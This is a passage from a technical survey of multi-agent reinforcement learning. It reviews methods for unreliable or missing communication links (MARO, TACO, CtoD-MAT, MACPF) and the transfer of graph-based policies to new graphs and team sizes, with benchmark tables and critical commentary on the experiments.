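Santos and colleagues combined each approach with independent Q-learning, QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO, a variant of MAPPO in which each agent learns alone. These are the average returns with QMIX over three training runs. The links fail at random in every column except the last, and higher numbers are better:

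| Task | Own observations only | Full links, then zeros | Dropout with flags | MARO | MARO with dropout | All links work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | −24.9 | −40.5 | −25.2 | −25.1 | −24.8 | −23.9 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −67.4 | −29.1 | −28.8 | −26.0 | −23.6 |
| SpreadXY-2 | −177.8 | −201.2 | −154.5 | −145.7 | −152.7 | −138.6 |
| SpreadXY-4 | −1,132.6 | −1,146.4 | −1,014.0 | −850.0 | −945.6 | −796.9 |
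| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −407.3 | −398.3 | −382.3 | −373.7 | −376.4 |
| Foraging | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

On five of the six tasks, policies trained with full links and then given zeros where links failed did worse than policies that never had links, although the difference on SpreadXY-4 is small. This is the same problem as in the hunter example, on a larger scale. On foraging, these policies would score about 0.68 if every link worked, so random failures reduce their return by almost two thirds.

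MARO avoids most of this loss. On SpreadXY-4, agents score 336 points more with perfect links than with no links, and MARO kept 84 per cent of that gain when half of the messages arrived on average. Dropout with flags kept 35 per cent. Positions in this task change smoothly, which suits a network that predicts small changes.

On foraging, MARO did worse than agents without links. Santos and colleagues suggest this was because its policies never had to rely almost entirely on predictions during training. Agents in this task also see only nearby food and teammates, so their observations can change abruptly when something comes into view, which is probably harder to predict. Training MARO with dropout, using predictions in place of the dropped observations, raised its score from 0.44 to 0.60.

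However, communication dropout during training can hurt performance. With MAPPO, agents on the foraging task scored 0.36 without links and 0.38 with plain MARO, but only 0.02 with dropout and 0.09 with MARO and dropout together. Santos and colleagues therefore recommend tuning dropout for each task.

They also plotted returns at fixed levels of p for some tasks and algorithms. MARO's return rose with p, and in the cases shown in the main comparison it did at least as well as agents without links even at p = 0. Communication dropout sometimes did worse than agents without links at p = 0, for example on SpreadXY-4 with MAPPO. On foraging with QMIX, plain MARO's return fell most at low values of p, and training with dropout largely corrected this.

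Even at p = 0, all agents in these experiments share their observations at the first time step. In HearSee, this tells one agent where the landmark is and the other its own starting position. If the landmark stays put and the agents can keep track of their own movements, they need little more information after that. The agents trained only on their own observations cannot use this shared information, so the comparison at p = 0 favours MARO.

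The results changed little when links could be more reliable in one direction than in the other. When the reliabilities also changed every five steps, most methods did slightly better. On SpreadXY-2 with QMIX, for example, MARO scored −143.5, compared with −147.3 when the reliabilities stayed fixed for the episode. This is probably because a link that almost always fails can then soon become more reliable.

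### TACO: fading messages out

If the team knows that it will have no links at all, it can prepare for that one case. TACO starts with full communication and gradually replaces each agent's incoming information with the agent's own guess. Attention first combines the teammates' summaries into a vector vᵢ, much as in DICG. A small network then estimates this vector from agent i's own history. Calling the estimate v̂ᵢ, the agent's value network receives

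v̄ᵢ = α v̂ᵢ + (1 − α) vᵢ

The weight α rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. The error in what the agent receives is α(v̂ᵢ − vᵢ), so early estimation errors do little harm, and the policy has time to adapt as their weight grows. Halfway through training, all messages are still necessary, at half their original weight. TACO thus prepares a team for having no links, rather than for losing some of them as MARO does.

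Training minimises the QMIX error plus a penalty on the squared difference between vᵢ and v̂ᵢ. The penalty also adjusts the attention, encouraging agents to share information that their teammates could have inferred. On the StarCraft map *MMM2*, Li and colleagues found that attention-weighted summaries helped QMIX more than a plain average or the true game state did, and that agents could reconstruct them more accurately. Units close together see much the same things, so each can guess what the other knows.

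Li and colleagues tested TACO on six SMAC maps, three SMACv2 scenarios and three football scenarios, with four seeds each. On SMAC, TACO without any messages at test time roughly matched a version of QMIX that kept its attention links, and it did better than that version on SMACv2 and football. On *MMM2*, a variant that kept full communication until the end of training learned more slowly than TACO and ended with a lower win rate.

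TACO's lead over the communicating version cannot come from better information, because agent i computes v̂ᵢ entirely from what it already has. A large enough QMIX network could also represent any policy that TACO has after training. The gain must therefore come from learning, and Li and colleagues credit the reconstruction penalty for it on SMACv2. They did not test a version with α = 1 from the start, which would have the penalty but no messages, so it is unclear how much the early communication contributed.

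Takayama and Fujita reduce the number of communicating agents instead of the weight of their messages. Their method, introduced in *CtoD-MAT* (2026), begins with all agents choosing in order, as in the Multi-Agent Transformer. During training, more and more agents switch to acting on their own observations, until none uses shared information. A separate network decides which agents remain in the central group. Takayama and Fujita also use the term "hybrid execution", but for this mixed stage of training and not for unreliable links. These are the median win rates after the last links have gone, in per cent:

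| Map | CtoD-MAT | HAPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *5m_vs_6m* | 96.8 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| *MMM2* | 96.9 | 90.6 | 96.9 |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 98.4 | 59.4 | 87.5 |
| *3s5z_vs_3s6z* | 88.3 | 65.6 | 78.1 |

HAPPO is a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another. The lead on *6h_vs_8z* is clear, but the gradual transition has not yet been shown to have caused it, because Takayama and Fujita leave an ablation of the schedule to future work and their network also differs from MAPPO's. Chen and Zhang's gradual removal of action dependencies, described earlier, gave a similar benefit over policies that were independent throughout.

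### MACPF: dependent policies in training, independent ones afterwards

Simply deleting a dependency can ruin a good joint policy. Suppose two agents must choose the same action, A or B. The first picks each action half the time, and the second copies it. If the second can no longer see the first's choice but still picks each action half the time, they match only half the time.

A team that sees the full state can act optimally even if its agents choose independently. Under the same assumption, Wang and colleagues prove that any dependent joint policy has an independent counterpart with the same expected return in every state. In this game, both agents could always choose A.

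MACPF trains both kinds of policy together. Each agent has a score for every action, plus a correction that depends on the actions of earlier agents:

dependent score = independent score + correction

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For example, the second agent's independent scores might be 2 for A and 0 for B. If the first agent picks B, a correction of −2 for A and +2 for B changes the scores to 0 and 2, so the second agent picks B with a probability of 88 per cent. Without the correction, it picks A with the same probability.

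During training, the dependent policies collect all the experience, and both the dependent and independent policies learn from it. At test time the team uses only the independent scores. The theorem guarantees that a good independent policy exists, but not that this training finds it. If the dependent team chose A for both agents exactly as often as B for both, the two actions would look equally good to each independent agent, and the agents could still choose different ones, though noise can break the tie.

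In a test game with four actions per agent and two optimal joint actions, MACPF's independent policies found an optimum in all five runs. QPLEX did so in three runs, FOP (the method MACPF builds on) in two, and QMIX and MAPPO in none.

Wang and colleagues then ran 18 StarCraft maps for two million steps each. They count MACPF as better than or level with the best of the other methods on 16 maps, where a difference within one standard deviation counts as level. These are some of the win rates, in per cent:

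| Map | MACPF | FOP | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *8m_vs_9m* | 91.9 | 57.1 | 91.6 | 85.0 |
| *8m_vs_9m*, shorter sight | 85.5 | 33.8 | 67.5 | 81.0 |
| *10m_vs_11m*, shorter sight | 88.8 | 38.4 | 70.2 | 51.4 |
| *corridor* | 69.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| *27m_vs_30m* | 72.6 | 45.0 | 53.2 | 78.0 |
| *6h_vs_8z* | 5.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 13.0 |

On the maps with shorter sight, agents also receive no information about their teammates. MACPF still did well there, even though the theorem does not cover agents with different observations. Wang and colleagues compared both kinds of policy throughout training on four maps, and the independent policies won about as often as the dependent ones. In a separate ablation, training without the dependent policies gave worse results on all four maps, which is good evidence that the dependencies helped the agents learn. The main drawback is that agents must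 choose their actions one at a time in training, which becomes slow for large teams.

### What no training can restore

The best possible returns with different amounts of communication always have the same order:

best with no links ≤ best with some links ≤ best with all links

This holds because agents can always ignore a message. TACO, CtoD-MAT and MACPF all produce final policies in which each agent uses only its own history, so none can exceed the first of these values. The hunter at the river can be right up to 80 per cent of the time without a radio, because its hearing gives it some of the lookout's information. If it were deaf, it would be right half the time, however it was trained.

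HearSee is a less artificial example. Without the shared first step, the agent that knows where the landmark is would never learn its own starting position. It could add up its movements, but it would then know only how far it had gone. The theorem behind MACPF does not apply here, because the agents do not both see the full state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that TACO has the same limit and may fail if the agents' observations are unrelated.

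Agents can sometimes pass on information even without a link. In Speaker Listener, the speaker can signal through its ordinary actions. It probably learned to do so with QMIX, since agents that shared no observations scored −24.9, close to the −23.9 of agents that shared everything. With MAPPO, the speaker did not learn to signal this way, and agents scored −59.6 without links, compared with −25.0 with all links.

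StarCraft is a favourable test for methods that remove communication, because nearby units see many of the same things. Good results there do not imply that a team could do without its links in a task like HearSee.

### Late and false messages

A link can also deliver wrong information, which is a different problem from delivering none. Sun and Firoozi (2026), in *CoDDP*, examined this with two simulated robot arms that learned from demonstrations instead of by reinforcement. Each arm has its own policy and sends the other its joint positions, the state of its gripper and its planned path. Sun and Firoozi compared this system with one that they had retrained without the channel. The results are average success rates on 15 tasks, with 30 trials per task:

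| Test condition | With the channel | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 79% | 74% |
| One arm held still for the first 40 steps | 75% | 71% |
| One arm's sensors corrupted (success of the other arm at its own part) | 64% | 82% |

With corrupted sensors, the channel passed false positions to the healthy arm and lowered its success rate by 18 percentage points. When the task was to put cans in a plastic box, the healthy arm succeeded in 17 per cent of trials with the channel and 90 per cent without it. But when the arms had to lift a pot together, the healthy arm succeeded in 83 per cent of trials with the channel and 63 per cent without it.

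The channel's benefit in the other two conditions is only four or five points, partly because both arms also receive images from a shared camera. The risk of a faulty sensor could therefore outweigh the value of communicating in these tasks. The delay affects one arm's movement, not its messages, so the result does not show how well the arms would perform with outdated information.

MARO can detect missing observations but not corrupted ones, so it would base its next predictions on a corrupted observation as if it were correct. In the 2025 journal version, *Centralized training with hybrid execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Santos, Carvalho and colleagues leave noisy and corrupted channels to future work. Late messages should be easier to handle if they are timestamped, because the predictor could start from the old observation and predict forward to the present.

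## Moving a trained policy to a different graph or team size

A trained policy may have to run on a different road map or with more robots than it was trained with. Many neural networks cannot do this. For example, a network that takes the concatenated observations of four agents has no input for a fifth. For this reason, *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) leaves ordinary MAPPO out of its tests on new team sizes.

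### Conditions for transfer

A policy can run on a new graph if it consists of functions that apply to any node or any edge. DCG meets this condition because all agents share one utility network and all pairs share one payoff network. Adding an agent only means evaluating the same networks more times.

The result should also not depend on how the agents are numbered. DCG averages each payoff over both orders of the pair, so swapping the two agents doesn't change it. But its agents also receive their identity numbers as inputs, and a ninth agent would have a number that never occurred in training. A transferable version would have to drop this input or replace it with something more general, such as the agent's role.

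Finally, the utility and payoff terms should stay on the same scale when the number of agents or edges changes. Böhmer and colleagues average the utilities and the payoffs for this reason, although they call averaging "not strictly necessary". If every payoff is 5, the average is 5 whether the graph has 28 edges or 120.

Averaging can also change which action looks best. Take the hunters' game with a penalty of 2, played by any two members of a team of eight on a full graph. DCG can represent it with a utility of −16 for catching and a payoff of 392 for a joint catch. After division by 8 and 28, a lone catch is worth −2 and a joint catch −4 + 14 = 10, as they should be. With the same functions in larger teams, the values are as follows:

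| Agents | Edges | One agent catches | Two agents catch together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | −2 | 10 |
| 16 | 120 | −1 | 1.27 |
| 32 | 496 | −0.5 | −0.21 |

With 32 agents, waiting looks better than a joint catch, although the hunt is the same. The payoffs shrink faster than the utilities because a full graph gains edges faster than agents. On a ring, edges and agents increase at the same rate, so the ranking would not change. Plain sums would give the right values here at any team size, but they have the opposite weakness, because each agent's single utility is added to more payoffs as the team grows.

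Transfer is one of DCG's five design principles, but Böhmer and colleagues state that they did not evaluate it. In their main experiments, which used teams of three to ten agents, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also did not move a trained model from one team size to another.

### Routing on 1,000 unseen graphs

*Towards Generalizability of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Graphs with Recurrent Message Passing* (Weil, Bao and colleagues, 2024) has the most thorough test on new graphs, though its method doesn't use payoffs. It trains agents to route data through communication networks, where each agent is a packet that must reach a destination. At every node, the packet either waits or takes one of three links. Packets earn separate rewards for arriving, so the task is less strictly cooperative than most others in this field.

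The method separates the nodes from the agents. Every node v keeps a state hᵛ, a vector that describes what it knows about the network, and updates it by exchanging messages with its neighbours:

h₀ᵛ = encode(hᵛ, mᵛ)

hₖ₊₁ᵛ = update(hₖᵛ, the sum of hₖʷ over all neighbours w)

Here mᵛ is the node's local observation, such as the packets waiting there and the delays on its links. Every node uses the same two functions. After the last round of messages, the node keeps its state for the next time step. Each packet combines its own observation with the state of its current node and the last states that node received from its neighbours. Q-learning trains the packets' network and the nodes' networks together.

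Each round of messages carries information across one link, so after k rounds a node can have information only about nodes at most k links away. On a line 1–2–3–4, information about node 4 takes at least three rounds to reach node 1, however large node 1's neural network is. The two most distant nodes in a test graph are 7.2 links apart on average and 12 at most, but over 99 per cent of node pairs are within eight links of each other. Weil and colleagues use only one round per time step to reduce communication. Because the nodes keep their states between steps, information travels as far in eight steps as it would in eight rounds within one step, but a packet's first choices rely mostly on local information.

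They measured this delay by training the nodes to predict their distances to all others. These are the mean squared errors on the test graphs:

| Rounds per step | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps | After 8 steps | After 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.98 | 2.91 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 3.02 | 1.07 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.26 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

At first, the error depends mainly on the total number of rounds. Four rounds give an error of about 1, whether they are spread over one, two or four steps. The errors at 32 steps arise instead because these networks trained on sequences of only eight steps, and their states drift if they run for longer. With one round per step, training on 16 steps cut the error after 32 steps from 3.75 to 0.46.

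For the routing task itself, Weil and colleagues trained on randomly generated graphs and tested on 1,000 others. The table shows how many packets arrived per step, averaged over three training runs. In the harder version, links have limited capacity and packets can block one another.

| Method | Unlimited capacity | Limited capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, using the full map | 3.54 | 2.26 |
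| GraphSAGE, eight rounds, no memory | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| A-DGN, eight rounds, no memory | 2.29 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent message passing | 3.12 | 2.10 |
| Recurrent message passing with masking | 3.49 | 2.38 |

The recurrent method generalises to new graphs, but without masking it delivers fewer packets than the shortest-path rule, partly because some packets travel in circles. In about 12 per cent of test episodes, at least one packet failed to arrive within 300 steps.

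Masking prevents these loops by barring each packet from nodes it has already visited. If a packet has no legal move, the system drops it and starts a new one elsewhere. With limited capacity, this happens to 0.1 packets per step, or about 4 per cent of those that leave the network. The shortest-path rule drops none, so masking achieves its 5 per cent lead in throughput partly by dropping packets. Masking is also a hand-written rule, so its results are little evidence of how well the learned policy generalises.

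### General policies against specialists

Weil and colleagues also trained ordinary Q-learning agents on single graphs, without messages between nodes. When capacity was unlimited, these agents matched the shortest-path rule. Without masking, the general policy delivered 12 per cent less than this rule, and with masking it delivered 1 per cent less.

The comparison is closer when capacity is limited. On four graphs, the specialists delivered between 7 per cent less and 9 per cent more than the shortest-path rule. Over all 1,000 graphs, the general policy delivered 7 per cent less than the rule without masking and 5 per cent more with it. Weil and colleagues did not train a specialist for every test graph, so these figures come from different sets of graphs and give only a rough idea of what a policy loses by being general. The general policy trained for 2.5 million steps, ten times as long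 as one specialist, so it saves training time if the user has more than ten graphs.

A general model can also adapt to some changes during an episode. In one test, the delay on a busy link rose from 2 steps to 10 partway through. All three specialist models failed to adapt, although they had performed slightly better before the change. One of the three general models outperformed even a shortest-path rule that recalculated its routes at every step, although none of the general models had been trained on such a change. The test covered only one link on one graph.

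All the graphs in these experiments have 20 nodes with three links each. The inputs include a separate entry for each node's identity, so the trained network has no input for a 21st node. The results therefore cover graphs with new connections between 20 nodes, not larger ones.

### Larger networks: antennas, patrols and railways

Bouton, Jeong and colleagues (2023) increased the number of agents in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Q-Networks for Antenna Tuning*. Each agent adjusts the tilt of one mobile-phone antenna, and the reward is the average signal quality across the network. A graph network combines information from nearby antennas and assigns a value to each agent's actions. The joint value is the sum of the agents' values, as in VDN.

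The agents were trained in networks of 57 antennas and tested in denser networks of up to 111. The sum of values would then be nearly twice as large as in training, while the reward is still an average. This does no harm when the team acts, because each antenna only compares the values of its own actions, but it would matter if training continued.

Bouton and colleagues trained and tested on both regular hexagonal layouts and random ones. Their method with attention had the best signal quality in every combination of training and test layouts. When trained on random layouts and tested on hexagonal ones, it did about as well as two other learned methods trained on hexagonal layouts. But when the training and test layouts differed, a simple rule that points each antenna at the middle of its area came close to some of the learned methods.

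In a patrolling task, robots must visit all the nodes of a map as often as possible. *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination* (Goeckner, Sui and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy with four agents on a map called Milwaukee and tested it with six on one called Cumberland. The test simulator also added walls and sensor noise. The policy uses ten rounds of messages, so each node's description can include information from nodes up to ten links away.

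With unlimited sight and perfect communication, the six robots left nodes unvisited for much less time than robots running three existing patrol algorithms did. They also did well when the experimenters removed two robots during a run, although no robots had dropped out in training. Goeckner and colleagues did not train a policy on Cumberland for comparison, so the results show that the policy transfers but not how much performance it loses.

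*Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Arcieri, Duthé and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to track maintenance around Zurich. Each node is 150 metres of track, and neighbouring sections are cheaper to repair together. The agents trained on small parts of a simulated network, then managed much larger ones without retraining. They did better than optimised maintenance rules and standard multi-agent methods. Their policies can handle additional nodes because they depend on local features of the track instead of node identities.

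### Does greater capacity hurt transfer?

A richer model can fit the training graph more closely but fail on a larger one. *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Carion, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2019) shows experimentally that this depends on which part of the model gets the extra capacity. In the experiment, a central controller assigns ambulances to victims by maximising a sum of learned scores. The simpler version scores each pairing of an ambulance with a victim. The richer version also scores each pair of assignments. This added score works like a payoff, although training does not fit it to a value.

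The scores themselves can depend either on the objects concerned or on the whole map. The table gives the average number of steps needed to pick up everyone, after training with two ambulances and four victims:

| Scores depend on | Pairwise scores | 2 ambulances, 4 victims | 8 ambulances, 15 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole map | No | 12.09 | 9.86 |
| Whole map | Yes | 11.44 | 10.3, with 1.1% of episodes unsolved |
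| Objects concerned | No | 11.98 | 9.71 |
| Objects concerned | Yes | 11.55 | 7.85 |

At the training size, the four versions differ by at most 0.65 steps. In the larger problem, pairwise scores help a great deal if they use only local information, but make results worse if they use the whole map. A whole map with 23 objects looks unlike anything in training, while two victims close together look the same at either size.

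Local pairwise scores do not always transfer well to larger teams. In StarCraft battles between flying units, Carion and colleagues trained with 15 units against 17 and tested with 60 against 67. The win rate was 72 per cent with pairwise scores and 33 per cent without. For ground troops, they trained with 10 against 10 and tested with 30 against 30, and the win rate was 6 per cent with pairwise scores and 74 per cent without. They attribute the failure to collisions between ground units, which make coordination harder to learn.

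The growing number of pairwise scores may also have contributed. They are added, not averaged, so each unit's own score counts for less against 29 pairwise scores in a team of 30 than against 9 in a team of 10. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the flying units had an even larger increase. But concentrating fire on one target is useful for them at any team size, so giving it too much weight may do little harm.

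*Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest test of DCG-style payoffs. Its method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), controls a single agent whose teammates come and go. GPL sums utilities and payoffs over a complete graph, using networks shared by all agents. Another network predicts the teammates' actions, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected value under those predictions, so it needs no max-plus search.

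GPL was trained in teams of up to three and tested in teams of up to five. In a hunting task, its return was 36.4, compared with 30.9 for a graph network that used the same predictions without payoffs. In a fort-defense task, the returns were 14.2 and 8.1. These results show that the advantage of payoffs can persist after a modest increase in team size. They do not show that payoffs transfer better than other methods, because GPL had also done better during training. They also do not test whether max-plus would still find good joint actions for a whole team after such an increase.

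Having fewer communication links can help or hurt transfer, depending on the task. *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams* (2019) trained teams of five agents with either restricted or unrestricted communication. When three more agents joined a task of covering landmarks, the success rate was 74 per cent with restricted communication and 41 per cent with unrestricted communication. When one more agent joined a formation task, the rates were 34 per cent with restricted communication and 91 per cent with unrestricted communication.

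### Architecture or training conditions?

Guresti and Ure (2021), in *Evaluating Generalization and Transfer Capacity of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept the architecture fixed and varied the team size in training. Each agent acts on its own observation, and only the critic uses a graph. These are some of their results, with rewards for predator–prey and success rates for traffic:

| Task | Agents in training | Test with 5 agents | Test with the larger team |
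|---|---|---|---|
| Predator–prey (larger team: 80) | 5 | 42.0 | 798.1 |
| Predator–prey (larger team: 80) | 80 | 11.2 | 789.6 |
| Traffic (larger team: 20) | 5 | 97% | 58% |
| Traffic (larger team: 20) | 20 | 99% | 79% |

Policies trained with small teams transfer well to large ones in predator–prey, while the reverse holds in traffic. A likely reason is that agents learn more from training in the harder setting. Predator–prey is harder with few agents because they have to learn to find a partner, while in a large team one is always near. Traffic is harder with many cars because they have to avoid each other more often.

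Training on the target size can also be too difficult. In *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL* (2026), a policy trained in three-against-three battles scored 0.224 in nine-against-nine battles, while the same design trained at nine against nine scored only 0.110. The results varied widely across the five seeds, but moving the small-team policy to the larger battles at least did not hurt its performance.

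Some of the apparent drop in performance from transfer comes from losing specialised roles. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) starts with four agents that have separate policies for collecting objects, and gives every member of a new team a copy of one of them. Five copies earned 3.6 per cent less than five agents trained from scratch. But even with the team size unchanged, four copies earned 7.1 per cent less than the original four agents.

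Two other recent tests lack such a comparison. In *Compact Latent Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2026), a system trained with three vehicles guided five through a junction without a collision in 94 of 100 episodes. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) moved policies from four robots to twelve by having each robot observe only its three nearest neighbours. Its most flexible architecture completed 67 per cent of a transport task and two simpler ones completed 45 and 32 per cent, but the standard deviations were about 40 points.

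For new graphs, the effects of architecture and training variety are harder to separate. In the routing experiments, GraphSAGE failed on the same kind of random graphs that the recurrent network learned from, so variety is not enough without a suitable architecture. But Weil and colleagues did not test whether a recurrent network trained on a single graph would work on others. Their general policy differs from the specialists in architecture, variety of training graphs and length of training. The patrol policy was trained on one map and still worked on another, so variety is not always necessary, but nobody tested whether training the same policy on several maps would improve it. The antenna experiments used a new layout in each episode for every method, so they offer no comparison with training on a fixed layout.

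Research on unfamiliar teammates gives some reason to expect varied training to help. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) found that training in many different environments improved cooperation with new partners, and suggested that this may be much more effective than training with many different partners.
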